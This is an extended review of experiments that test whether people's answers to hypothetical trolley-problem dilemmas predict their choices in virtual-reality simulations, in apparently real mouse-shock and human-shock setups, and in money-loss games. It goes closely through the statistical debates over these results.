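Colman and colleagues think people may consider more than whether an act is permissible when they decide whether to do it, which is a simpler explanation than two separate mental processes. The small stakes may also have mattered, since a participant might object in principle to using one child to protect five others, but not strongly enough to let four more children go without a meal.

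### On paper, on a screen and in a headset

Other researchers simulated the deaths instead of using smaller real harms. In 2012, Navarrete and colleagues built the switch case as a three-dimensional virtual scene. To save the five, some participants had to pull a lever and others had to leave it alone. In *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas* (2014), Patil, Cogoni and colleagues had 40 people both answer written dilemmas and face them in a simulation.

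*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) was the first study to simulate the footbridge case. Participants wore a headset, stood behind a large man on the bridge, and had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. A separate group read the case and said whether pushing the man was acceptable and whether they would do it.

In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) had participants respond to dilemmas with physical force. In the first experiment, participants read 15 dilemmas about up-close killing and answered by pushing or pulling a robot arm, which resisted the push as a body might. They wore no headset and saw no victims. In the second experiment, participants wore a headset and pushed a heated, silicone-covered sculpture of a large person's back, which toppled if they pushed hard enough.

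The table gives the share of utilitarian responses in each study. The figures for Navarrete and Patil come from *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, December 2025), a review of 29 papers.

| Study | People | Case | On paper | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navarrete and colleagues | 293 | Switch | – | 90.5% when they had to act, 88.5% when they had to refrain |
| Patil and colleagues | 40 | Switch-type | 76% | 95% |
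| Francis and colleagues, 2016, first study | 40 | Footbridge | 20% acceptable, 10% would do it | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, second study | 60 | Footbridge | 10% acceptable, 10% would do it | 63% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2017, robot arm | 40 | 15 up-close killings | 33% acceptable, 41% would do it | 54% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2017, sculpture | 25 | Footbridge | – | 56% |

In the two 2016 studies combined, 7 of the 50 people who read the footbridge case called pushing acceptable and 5 said they would push, while 33 of the 50 people in the headset pushed. The large gap is therefore between the written answers and what people did in the headset. The two written questions got nearly the same answers, although a sample this small could easily miss an eight-point gap like Tassy's. Francis and her co-authors treat both written answers as judgements and the push as an action, but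 the written and headset versions differed in other ways besides the use of a joystick.

For example, a voice in the headset told participants, "if you want to save the people you could push the large person", whereas participants given the written version read both that the man would die and that the five would live. The voice also suggested pushing moments before participants had to decide. In the second 2016 study, the people in the headset also happened to score higher on psychopathy than those who read the text.

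The researchers tested some other explanations. People who answered written dilemmas with a joystick responded no differently from people who used a keyboard. Participants who played more video games were no more likely to push the man. Most of those who pushed him did so before the five people on the track began to shout.

The robot-arm experiment is closer to a test of action alone, because both groups read text. With the arm, 54 per cent of responses were utilitarian, compared with 41 per cent for the written question "Would you do it?", a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Most of the gap in the headset studies may therefore come from seeing and hearing the scene, or from the voice, rather than from having to move an arm.

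### Which results have held up

Later studies confirm that people push more often in simulations of the footbridge case than they endorse pushing on paper. The clearest comparison is in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, because all 48 participants did both tasks. Some had drunk alcohol and others a placebo, but this made no reliable difference. By the rates Pucci and Gagliardi give for each group, 34 people pushed the man in virtual reality, but only 6 endorsed pushing in writing. At least 28 people therefore pushed without endorsing it on paper, so the gap can't be due to different people doing each task.

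The size of the gap varies widely. In *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021), a study of 107 people, 43 per cent pushed in virtual reality and 31 per cent endorsed pushing on paper. In another experiment in the review, with 82 people, the rates were 53 to 55 per cent in the simulation and 18 to 27 per cent on paper. The gap is usually smaller in the switch case, where most people already accept the sacrifice on paper. Pucci and Gagliardi report that the format sometimes makes little difference in driving simulations.

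The result is better supported than the explanations proposed for it. Many researchers attribute the extra pushing to visual salience, meaning that people who can see the five victims care more about the consequences of doing nothing. But when the researchers who ran the 82-person experiment made those consequences more vivid in a second study, participants did not push more often. *Why do people seem to be more utilitarian in VR* (2023) also argues that the theory from which researchers derived this explanation doesn't predict it.

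The evidence on emotion is inconsistent too. In Navarrete's study, people who were more physically aroused made fewer utilitarian choices, and in Patil's they made more. Francis and her co-authors found no relation between heart rate and choice in either of their 2016 studies. Psychopathy came close to predicting who would push in the first study but did not predict it in the second.

The reasons participants gave in the 2021 study are a problem for Tassy's theory. People who read the dilemma referred more often to abstract principles and to consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law. People in the headset referred more often to the people on the bridge and the track. If acting makes us think more about what will happen to us, the people in the headset should have mentioned consequences for themselves more often than the readers did.

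Patil's results also depended on the order of the tasks. Participants who read the dilemmas first often chose differently in the simulation, whereas those who began with the simulation tended to repeat their choices on paper. The simulation evidently influenced later written answers, so researchers who want people's initial views need to collect them before the simulation.

### Is a push in a headset a real decision?

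Participants in a headset know that nobody will get hurt, so their choice is hypothetical, even though they make it with their hands, under time pressure and with the victims in view. Navarrete and colleagues noted in 2012 that real acts have legal, reputational and emotional consequences that virtual ones lack. They described simulation as an intermediate step between a questionnaire and real life.

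The best evidence that people take the simulation seriously is their heart rate. In the 2016 studies, it rose by five or six beats a minute during the virtual dilemma but fell when participants pushed a shape in a virtual control task. However, the measurement included the moments after the decision, when participants watched someone die in the simulation, and a frightening film can also raise the pulse of people who know it isn't real.

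Critics cited by Pucci and Gagliardi give several reasons why participants might treat these scenes as a game. Nobody explained why they were standing on a bridge, and a disembodied voice suggested the push. In Patil's simulation, participants hung above the tracks and went through eight disasters in quick succession, while the surviving characters stood motionless. If the scene feels like a game, pushing has no real consequences and is more interesting than waiting. Francis and colleagues reply that people are not generally readier to act in virtual reality, since participants in another study were less willing to risk their own lives in virtual reality than on paper. That is evidence against a simple urge to press buttons, but the voice may still have influenced participants.

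Making the push feel real did not clearly change behaviour. If touching a victim holds people back, fewer people should push a warm sculpture than a joystick. Of the 25 people given the sculpture, 56 per cent pushed it, compared with 63 per cent of the 30 given the joystick. With groups this small, the true rate for the sculpture could be from about 33 points lower to 19 points higher than for the joystick.

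A more convincing simulation would also create an ethical problem. Some of the critics argue that if an experience would be wrong to put someone through in reality, it is also wrong in a simulation that feels real. By that standard, a footbridge scene realistic enough to reveal how people would behave may be too disturbing to run.

A study in which the same people make both virtual and real choices would settle whether one predicts the other. The 2017 experiments did not attempt this, and Francis and colleagues state that they were not trying to predict real-life behaviour. Until someone runs such a study, the headset results are good evidence that the way a dilemma is presented changes hypothetical choices, but weak evidence about what people do when someone will really be hurt.

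### May I, would I, should they

Students in Tassy's study judged the sacrifices acceptable in 43 per cent of their answers and said they would make them in 51 per cent. Because this eight-point gap crosses the halfway mark, a newspaper could accurately report that most answers were no or that most were yes, depending on which question it used.

Researchers sometimes confuse whether people call an act acceptable with whether they would do it. Pucci and Gagliardi list 41 per cent as the judgement figure for the robot-arm experiment, but that figure is for the question "Would you do it?" The figure for acceptability was 33 per cent. Wording can also affect answers to questions that are only about morality. *Moral judgment reloaded* describes an experiment by O'Hara and colleagues in which people judged the same transgressions more severely when the question used "wrong" or "inappropriate" than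 when it used "forbidden" or "blameworthy".

Asking what an institution should do differs from asking whether an act is acceptable or whether the respondent would do it. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents say it is acceptable for an agency to license a hazardous technology. Some of them may think it is also acceptable to refuse the licence, so the agency can't conclude that 60 per cent want it to go ahead. Respondents who are asked whether the agency should license the technology have to choose between the two.

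Tassy and colleagues also cite work by Nadelhoffer and Feltz in which people answered dilemmas differently depending on whether they or someone else had to act. Clara might trust herself with the switch but not trust an agency to count the deaths honestly. Or she might refuse to endanger her own son but still want officials to ignore whose son he is. Her answer about her own conduct would then reflect a loyalty to him that she doesn't want the agency to share.

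No participant in these experiments was asked what an institution should do, so the results don't show how to infer a policy preference from a personal answer. An agency that wants to know whether the public would resent a decision could ask people whether the decision is permissible. If it wants to predict how many people will use a risky product that endangers others, it should ask what they would do and check the answers against sales. If it wants guidance on whether to license the product, it has to ask people that question directly.

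## The mouse experiment, its critics and its replication

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), psychologists at Ghent University, replaced the people on the tracks with mice to study a choice with victims that seemed real, which virtual reality can't offer. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, they tested whether answers to written dilemmas predict who will send a painful electric shock to one mouse to spare five others. They concluded that research with such dilemmas has "little predictive value for actual behavior". Four teams published commentaries the following year, and two reanalysed the data and found less support for that conclusion than the researchers had claimed.

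### Two cages and a button

The participants were students who received course credit. First, 208 of them answered ten sacrificial dilemmas online, most involving up-close killing. They rated how morally appropriate the sacrifice would be on a scale from 1 to 5, and separately rated how appropriate it would be to refuse. They also filled in questionnaires on psychopathy, empathy, enjoyment of hard thinking and other traits that earlier studies had linked to dilemma answers.

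One to two weeks later, the researchers invited each student to the laboratory alone. Fifteen didn't come and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192. Before the students went in, an experimenter told them that they would have to make a real ethical decision and could leave at any time without losing credit. Many students would have heard of Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants obeyed orders to give another person shocks, so the experimenter added that this study was not about obedience.

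Inside, a shock machine was wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the background. The shock was fake, so nothing happened when the timer reached zero. A second experimenter took the student to another room, asked about the decision and explained the deception.

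Another 83 students from the same pool answered the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button.

The researchers used mice because human victims would have had to consent. In their view, a volunteer can't stand in for the unwilling victim of a trolley problem.

### More people pressed than said they would

In the laboratory, where the choice seemed real, 84 per cent of students pressed the button, but only 66 per cent of those who read the description said they would. The true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 29 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the setting made no difference, was 0.017, which is below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05.

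However, the two groups differed in more than whether the mice were real. Students in the laboratory had 20 seconds to decide, with an experimenter in the room, while the readers had no timer and no audience. The paper also does not mention assigning students to the groups at random. Some of the gap may therefore come from time pressure or being watched.

Bostyn and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. People may misjudge a situation they have never been in, or they may answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous. Colman and colleagues suggest a "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people fail to foresee what they will want when agitated. Greene's dual-process theory seems to predict the opposite result, since live mice should provoke more emotion and therefore more refusals.

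Quinlan and Cohen think the gap needs no special moral explanation. They propose that people use the same decision process in both settings but have a lower threshold for pressing in the real one, which could leave people's ranking unchanged. This account is simple and plausible, but it doesn't explain why the real setting lowers the threshold.

The original paper also argues that students who pressed the button did so out of "a genuine concern for the greater good". Its main reason is that psychopathy was associated with approving of sacrifice in the written dilemmas but did not predict the real decision. This is weak evidence about motives, because none of the other traits, including empathy, predicted the real decision either. Evans and Brandt (2019) add that only the laboratory group answered the trait questionnaires. It is therefore unknown whether these traits would have predicted the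 hypothetical mouse decision any better.

### What the written dilemmas predicted

The gap in pressing is a difference in overall rates. The researchers also tested rank-order consistency, meaning whether students who rated the ten sacrifices as more appropriate were more likely to choose the shock for the single mouse. The table gives the odds ratio for each extra point on the five-point scale, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the published odds ratios and test statistics.

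| Group | People | Chose to press | Odds ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical mice | 83 | 66% | 2.14 | 1.08 to 4.25 | 0.030 |
| Apparently real mice | 192 | 84% | 1.35 | 0.66 to 2.74 | 0.406 |

In the hypothetical group, an odds ratio of 2.14 means that if 66 per cent of students with an average score say they would press, about 81 per cent of those who scored one point higher would say the same. In the laboratory, an odds ratio of 1.35 means that a one-point higher score would raise the share who pressed from 84 to about 88 per cent. If the written dilemmas had predicted the real decision as strongly as the hypothetical one, the share would have risen to about 92 per cent. Only about 30 people refused to press, so a difference between 88 and 92 per cent is hard to detect.

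The interval for the laboratory group therefore includes both no association and one as strong as in the hypothetical group, so it doesn't show that there is no link. As evidence that there is none, the paper reports a Bayes factor of 5.61 in favour of no association, which means the data were 5.61 times as likely under that hypothesis as under one with an association.

A Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes that the rival hypothesis predicts, and here those were far too large. The rival hypothesis implied a probability of about 39 per cent that a one-point difference on the scale would multiply or divide the odds by more than 12. If it instead predicts odds ratios mostly between 0.4 and 2.7, the Bayes factor falls to about 1.4, which is hardly evidence for either hypothesis.

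Answers to the written dilemmas did predict how quickly students pressed and how they felt about the real decision. Among students who pressed, those who scored one point higher on approval of sacrifice pressed about 1.4 seconds sooner. Among all 192 students, a one-point higher score went with 0.60 points less doubt and 0.70 points less discomfort, each on a seven-point scale. Empathy for mice was associated with more discomfort, but not with the choice.

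These links suggest that the ten dilemmas measured something relevant to the real decision. The links may also have been easier to detect because a seven-point rating shows differences among people who would all count as "pressed". But students reported their doubt and discomfort after choosing, so the ratings may partly reflect how they justified their choice.

### Significant in one group but not in the other

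Evans and Brandt accepted that more people pressed in the laboratory. They objected to the inference that dilemma answers predict hypothetical choices better than real ones. The researchers had drawn it because the association was significant only in the hypothetical group. To support it, they needed to test whether the two associations differed.

The published figures allow a rough version of the test. These regressions use the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 0.76 for the hypothetical group and 0.30 for the laboratory group, a difference of 0.46. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, are about 0.35 and 0.36, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.35² + 0.36²), or about 0.50. The difference is smaller than its standard error, and it would have to be almost twice that error to be significant.

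The mistake is easy to make because a significance threshold turns a continuous measure into a yes or no. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same, but only the first is significant at the 0.05 threshold. An identical association can also be significant in one group and not in another just because the first group is larger.

Evans and Brandt ran the full test by pooling both groups and adding an interaction, a term that measures how much the association between dilemma answers and choices differs between the groups. Its odds ratio was 1.62 (p = 0.32). In the pooled data, people who approved more of sacrifice were more likely to choose to press (odds ratio 1.68, p = 0.03). The Bayes factor was 3.47 in favour of no interaction, but the study had only a 46 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized one. Evans and Brandt therefore thought readers could either suspend judgement or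 tentatively conclude that dilemma answers predict real and hypothetical choices about equally well.

In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that they had not shown a difference, and called the lack of a properly powered test "perhaps a missed opportunity". They had included the hypothetical group only to check that people treat a dilemma about mice like one about humans. But they warned against reading much into the pooled result. Suppose a company finds no effect in a large trial of a cancer drug, then adds data from a few patients who received effective radiotherapy. The pooled treatments may look effective, and the interaction may not be significant, but this doesn't show that the drug works.

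The warning is fair, since the hypothetical group may account for most of the pooled association. But it depends on the laboratory results being good evidence that there was little or no association in that group. Bostyn and Roets say they are, because the laboratory study had an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant result (its power) if the true odds ratio was 1.74, and at least a 97 per cent chance if it was 2.14.

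Those figures are hard to reconcile with the published results. With a standard error of 0.36, the study would detect an odds ratio of 2.14 only about 56 per cent of the time, and 1.74 about a third of the time. The power calculation's higher figures would require a standard error of about 0.20, which is roughly what a study of this size would give if the predictor were measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation on the ten dilemmas was 0.70 points, so the calculation may have treated the effect of one standard deviation and the effect of one point as the same.

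Bostyn and Roets also calculated a Bayes factor of 5.11 for a positive interaction, meaning a stronger association on paper than in the laboratory. They compared it with Evans and Brandt's 3.47 and concluded that a positive interaction was about 1.5 times as credible as none. But the two numbers don't seem comparable. The data give a value of about 5 for a positive interaction over a negative one, whereas 3.47 is for no interaction over an interaction in either direction.

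If that is how they got the 5.11, the data raise the probability that any interaction is positive from 50 to 84 per cent, a factor of 1.67. Dividing 3.47 by 1.67 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.1 in favour of no interaction over a positive one. The evidence would then count slightly against the reply's conclusion, though it is too weak to settle the question.

Even a significant interaction would have been hard to interpret. The hypothetical group answered the ten dilemmas and the mouse question in one sitting, while the laboratory group had one to two weeks between the two tasks. A wish to appear consistent, or a passing mood, could have strengthened the association in the hypothetical group alone. A fairer comparison would have both groups wait between the dilemmas and the mouse decision.

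### Choices about mice and judgements about people

Colman and colleagues objected that the study did not answer its own question of whether moral judgements predict behaviour. The original researchers asked students to judge ten sacrifices of human beings, but not whether it was morally appropriate to shock the single mouse. A student could think it wrong to kill one person to save five but fine to hurt one mouse to spare five, and so could press the button without acting against her own moral judgement.

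Bostyn and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the moral conflict has the same structure whether the victims are mice or people, and pointed out that the ten dilemmas predicted choices about hypothetical mice. This reasonably answers the worry that using mice makes the dilemma meaningless. But it doesn't show how judgements about the mouse dilemma relate to behaviour, and they don't address that question directly in their later reply to Colman and colleagues.

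The commentary also cited a conflicting result from the research on meals at a Ugandan orphanage. In a hypothetical version, 91 per cent of British and 73 per cent of Chinese participants said they would click the switch, but in the real version 80 and 49 per cent did. People were less willing to act when the choice was real, the opposite of what happened with the mice.

Bostyn and Roets replied that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so every choice left the children with more food than they would otherwise have had. They added that the loss happened weeks later on another continent, whereas the mice were in the room. These differences might explain the reversal, but neither experiment varied them one at a time. Until someone does, an agency can't correct survey answers by adding 18 points, because in another setting it might need to subtract 11 or 24.

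Colman and colleagues also criticised the deception and questioned whether students who knew about Milgram believed the shocks were real. Experimental economists have banned deception since the 1990s, partly because people who have been deceived become suspicious of later studies.

Bostyn and Roets replied that an experiment's setup only has to be believable, and that shocking the mice when the timer ran out would not have changed what students believed beforehand. Most students had found the decision very uncomfortable, rating their discomfort 5.34 out of 7 on average. Only 12 were completely certain that there would be no shock, and excluding them did not change the results.

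Many others had doubts, though. On a scale from 0 (certain that the machine would deliver shocks) to 100 (certain that it would not), the students' average answer was 55. They gave this rating during the debriefing, so hindsight may have raised it. If the rating is accurate, the average student thought the shock was slightly more likely to be fake than real.

The typical student was therefore choosing which mice would face a risk of pain. Even if a student doubted the machine, a 45 per cent chance of a shock for five mice was still five times as bad as the same chance for one. But doubt might have made students less reluctant to break a rule against causing harm, which could be one reason why so many pressed. The researchers found no sign of this when they tested whether a student's level of scepticism altered the results.

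### What are the dilemmas supposed to do?

Plunkett and Greene (2019) raised a statistical objection and a more basic one. The statistical objection was about how the original paper used students' two ratings of each dilemma, one for the sacrifice and one for refusing. Its main analysis treated these as separate predictors and focused on the rating of the sacrifice. Plunkett and Greene thought it more natural to subtract one rating from the other, because pressing the button is a choice between the two options.

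The difference between the ratings predicted the real decision somewhat better, with an odds ratio of 1.56 and a p-value of 0.077. The p-value falls to 0.038 in a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the expected direction. The Bayes factor was 0.95, so the data no longer favoured the hypothesis of no association. Plunkett and Greene also noticed that the rating for refusing came close to significance on its own (p = 0.081), a result the original paper had mentioned only in an endnote.

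Bostyn and Roets objected that a difference score discards information, because it is the same for a student who finds both options appropriate and one who finds neither appropriate. They also pointed out that the rating for refusing did not predict choices about the hypothetical mice, so its near-significant link with the real decision may be due to chance.

Neither analysis settles the matter. Plunkett and Greene had a good reason to use the difference score, but they chose it after the data were public, and a one-tailed test is less persuasive when chosen that late. But if a reasonable change in the analysis can move the Bayes factor from 5.61 to 0.95, the data are not strong evidence for either side.

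Plunkett and Greene's more basic objection was that trolley dilemmas are more useful for studying the contrast between cases, such as why most people accept throwing the switch but not pushing the man, than for predicting individual behaviour. The reliability paradox applies here too, because if everyone gave the same pair of answers, the contrast would still need an explanation but the answers could not predict who would do what.

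Plunkett and Greene do expect answers to dilemmas to have some connection with real-life behavior. They cite studies in which people with psychopathy or certain kinds of brain damage, who behave badly in daily life, also give more utilitarian answers to cases like the footbridge. But these studies compare people with severe problems to everyone else. A test that distinguishes those groups may still be little help in predicting which of two ordinary students will press a button.

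Bostyn and Roets made two sound replies. They said that their comparison of real and hypothetical mice is itself a contrast between cases, like the one between the switch and the footbridge. They also saw value in studying differences between people, and noted that Plunkett and Greene had cited such studies to defend the dilemmas.

The remaining commentary did not contest the findings. According to the reply, the commentary argued that few people ever face a trolley-like decision but nearly everyone judges those who do, and that hypothetical dilemmas help explain these judgements. Bostyn and Roets largely agreed but thought such decisions were more common than the commentary suggested. Their example was a white lie, which does a small wrong for a greater good.

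### The replication and the surviving claims

Bostyn and Roets called for large, preregistered replications by other laboratories. The original study was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

A study with the same design would need about 2,200 people, eight times as many as the original, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction as large as the one Evans and Brandt estimated. Asking each person to make several real choices could reduce that number, because a single button press is a noisy measure.

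Bostyn, Dierckx and others published a replication in *Collabra: Psychology* in 2025. Leaving its results aside, the 2018 data and the debate about them support some of the original claims much better than others.

The difference in how many people pressed has held up best, since none of the commentaries disputed it. The evidence supports it for this setup, but doesn't show that people are generally more willing to sacrifice when a choice is real. The links with speed, doubt and discomfort have also held up, but they still need to be confirmed in a study that specifies them in advance.

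The claim that dilemma answers don't predict real behaviour is much less secure. Bostyn said in a press release about the study, the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, that hypothetical judgement "appeared to be largely unrelated to real-life behavior". The data are compatible with that, but also with a useful degree of prediction. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn later reported a "very modest" link in an experiment with human volunteers. Dilemmas may predict real choices less well than hypothetical ones, but the mouse experiment did not show this.

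## Experiments with electric shocks to people and losses of money

Students in the mouse experiment had nothing to gain by pressing the button. In ordinary life, people who endanger others often gain something, like a driver who speeds to get home sooner or a company that saves money by skipping a safety test. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) studied such choices by allowing people to keep money if they let someone else receive painful shocks.

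### Twenty pounds and a stranger's pain

In the real version, 20 participants each received a £20 note and met a stranger who was secretly working with the researchers. Each participant felt a mild sample shock, then went to another room and made 20 decisions. Each time, they could spend up to £1 to weaken the next shock to the stranger. Spending the full £1 cancelled the shock, and spending nothing left it at its strongest. They then watched a video of the stranger's hand reacting to a real shock, which the researchers had recorded beforehand. At the end, participants multiplied their remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so keeping the whole £20 could earn them up to £200.

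These participants kept £12.52 on average before the multiplication, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average.

When the researchers described the task to 88 other people, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real. So an agency that distrusts what people say about themselves can't just ask them how others will behave.

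The £11 gap probably overstates the difference between what people say and what they do, because the two groups answered different questions. The readers chose between spending their £20 to stop all the shocks and keeping it, and seem to have had no way to say they would have paid to stop half of them. Their published average and spread are exactly what we would get if two of them kept everything and 24 kept nothing. People in the real version had 20 chances to compromise, and someone who kept even 5p counted as keeping money.

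Disbelief is a less likely explanation. After the researchers excluded four people with serious doubts, the average doubt rating among the others was 1.85 on a scale from 1 (complete belief) to 8. The 15 most convinced participants still kept £11.75.

In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues kept the money and shocks imaginary but added detail to the situation in steps. One group of 63 people read a longer description. Another 18 worked through the 20 decisions on a computer. A further 15 did the same after meeting the stranger and feeling the sample shock. Their session matched the real one except that they had no money and saw a blue screen instead of the video. People kept significantly more with each step, and the last group's average did not differ reliably from that of the people with real money (p = 0.91).

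The researchers attribute the gap in the first study largely to the pull of real money. But the second study suggests a different cause, because its most detailed version closed the gap without real money. With groups of 15 and 20, the study could have missed a difference of about £3, but that is much less than £11.

It is harder to tell which details mattered, because the computer version probably added the graded scale along with the extra realism. The group that met the stranger kept more money, although we might expect meeting the stranger to make people kinder. Perhaps the sample shock reassured them, since people in the real version rated its pain at only 3.25 out of 10.

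A hypothetical question can therefore give roughly the right average if it closely resembles the real decision. In this case, that resemblance required a laboratory, a shock machine and an actor, and nobody can practise living with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

This choice sets self-interest against harm, so it isn't a sacrificial dilemma. Keeping the money spares nobody else any harm, so it is not a utilitarian response, and a deontologist would object to it too. The study also can't show whether the people who said they would keep more actually kept more, because each person took part in only one version.

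### Two volunteers or one

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues gave 794 people a real sacrificial choice with human victims. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas, including the trolley problem and whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout if the bomb would also hit a nearby kindergarten.

Two weeks later, each participant entered a laboratory where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them were about to receive a painful but safe shock. The participant could let this happen or redirect the shock to the third person. In the up-close version, redirecting it meant walking over to the third person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder.

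The three people were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real and participants watched them happen. This is a clear improvement on the mouse experiment, in which many students doubted the shock. But these victims had agreed to take part, and in 2018 the team itself had objected to using human volunteers for that reason. A participant who reasons that all three people have accepted the risk of a shock may not think that redirecting it wrongs anyone, which makes the usual objection to sacrifice much weaker.

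Answers to the hypothetical dilemmas predicted who redirected the shock, but descriptions of how well vary. According to the paper's abstract, the answers "moderately predict" real behaviour. Bostyn, in the later essay, calls the connection "only very modest", and Dickinson writes that the dilemmas have "some predictive power". None of these descriptions includes a coefficient.

With 794 people, even a correlation of 0.07 is statistically significant, so we can't infer much about the strength of the correlation from the sample size. Psychologists commonly call a correlation of about 0.1 small and one of about 0.3 moderate. Suppose that half of all participants redirect the shock, and that we compare the half who approve most of sacrifice in the dilemmas with the half who approve least. If the correlation between belonging to the more approving half and redirecting the shock is 0.1, 55 per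 cent of that half redirect it, compared with 45 per cent of the other half. At 0.3, the figures are 65 and 35 per cent. In either case, a prediction about one person would often be wrong.

The first of the two studies also compared participants who had to act close to the victim with participants who could act from a distance. *Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported this study alone, with 438 participants. Distance made no significant difference to what they chose. If the two groups were equal in size and about three-quarters of people redirected the shock, the study would probably have detected a difference of 12 percentage points or more, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

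This null result fits poorly with Greene's theory, which predicts that people are more reluctant to harm someone up close. It isn't evidence against the distinction between the switch and the footbridge, though, because in both versions of the experiment the participant redirected an existing threat, as in the switch case, and nobody used the third person's body to stop the shock. Thomson's account therefore gives no reason to expect distance to matter here.

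The second study varied whether the potential victims were men or women, and this had no significant effect either.

### The same choice again

After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, participants faced the same decision again, and about a third switched. Bostyn says that knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second, which seems odd because about two-thirds made the same choice both times.

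The two statements are compatible if most people redirect the shock each time. Suppose 77 per cent of people redirect it in each round, and their first choice doesn't affect their second. Then 17.7 per cent (0.77 × 0.23) would redirect it only the first time and another 17.7 per cent only the second time, so about 35 per cent would switch. The other 65 per cent would make the same choice both times only because redirecting is popular.

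Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly. If a participant redirects the shock both times, one person suffers two shocks and the other two people suffer none. If the participant redirects it only once, each of the three people suffers one shock, so there are three shocks in total instead of two. A participant who switches for this reason acts on the same principle in both rounds, even though one response is utilitarian and the other is deontological.

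This makes the reliability of the real choice hard to measure. Psychologists usually estimate reliability by repeating a measure, but here the first round changed the situation in the second. Someone who switches may have a stable concern for fairness, so the switching is not just measurement error. The researchers can't use it to estimate how much measurement error weakened the link between the real choice and answers to the dilemmas.

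Some of the reasons people gave also fit the two labels poorly. One participant said the single person "was already unlucky to be sitting alone", while the other two had each other. Sparing the single person would count as a deontological response, but this reason concerns how much each person would suffer. Another participant thought fate had decided who sat where and didn't want to be responsible for choosing the victim. That is closer to what the CNI model calls a preference for inaction than to respect for a rule against harm. Others gave the expected reasons, such as preferring one victim to two or refusing to cause harm.

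Surveys about hazards usually leave out the history that mattered so much in the second round. People who would accept a new chemical plant in a district with none might reject it in a district that already has three.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

Economists usually study harm by using losses of money, because they can pay out exactly what they promise without deceiving anyone. *Using ethical dilemmas to predict antisocial choices with real payoff consequences* (Dickinson and Masclet, 2019) tested whether answers to trolley dilemmas predict who will pay to make someone else poorer.

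A 2018 discussion paper reports an experiment with 150 students at the University of Rennes. It began with trolley cases that varied how many people an action would save and how many it would kill, though 12 students chose to skip this part. Some cases contained no dilemma. In one, students could save six people without anyone dying, and the researchers classed failing to do so as an immoral omission. In others, the same number of people would die whatever the student did, so they classed choosing to kill as an immoral commission.

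In the same session, students could give up some of their own earnings to destroy part of another student's. A student who was earning less than the other might do this to narrow the gap. The researchers called it nastiness when a student who was already level or ahead did it, since that could only create or widen a lead.

Students who had made immoral choices in the trolley cases were more likely to destroy money, especially out of nastiness, but students who were more willing to sacrifice some people to save others were not more likely to do so. Clara and Dan differ in much the same way.

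Carelessness might explain part of the result. More than 20 per cent of students did not act to save six people even though doing so had no downside. It is hard to believe that so many were indifferent, so some had probably misread the question or clicked at random. If they were still not paying attention in the money game, they might have destroyed money for no reason, which would create a link between the two tasks without any nastiness. A passing mood could also have created a link, because the students did both tasks within about an hour.

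### A dollar on the tracks

Dickinson avoided this problem in the Payoff-Trolley game by recruiting 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley questions four to five years earlier. A bad mood doesn't last that long, and few participants can have remembered their answers well enough to repeat them to be consistent.

In the game, a trolley runs towards bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. The player can do nothing or pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track. The 15 scenarios cover every combination of zero, one, three or five bags on each track, except the one with no bags on either. The player's own bonus is safe, so the player has no selfish reason to prefer either option.

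Dickinson called participants utilitarian if they minimised the number of lost bonuses in all 12 scenarios with unequal numbers on the two tracks. Six of these scenarios require a sacrifice, because both tracks hold bonuses and saving the larger number means losing the smaller. In the other six, one track is empty, so nobody has to lose a bonus.

People whom Dickinson had classed as utilitarian on their old answers were 13 percentage points more likely to be utilitarian across all 12 scenarios. This estimate allows for age, sex, sleepiness, concern for others' earnings and performance on puzzles that reward careful thought. In the six sacrificial scenarios, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.058 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.12 in a two-tailed one). The one-tailed test is more defensible here than in the debate over the mice, because Dickinson had committed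 to a predicted direction before collecting the data.

The difference between the estimates of 13 and 7 points could easily be due to chance. The p-values imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 4 to 22 points for the first and −2 to 16 points for the second, which overlap heavily. The results therefore don't show that old answers predict easy choices but not sacrificial ones. Evans and Brandt made the same point about the mouse experiment.

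A ceiling effect also made the sacrificial choices hard to predict. The published percentages imply that 261 of the 301 participants, or 87 per cent, made the utilitarian choice in all six sacrificial scenarios. Only the other 40 ever chose differently, which left little variation to predict from the earlier answers. Immoral omissions varied even less. People who had made one in the hypothetical cases were 18 percentage points more likely to make one in the game, but only 14 people in the whole sample did so.

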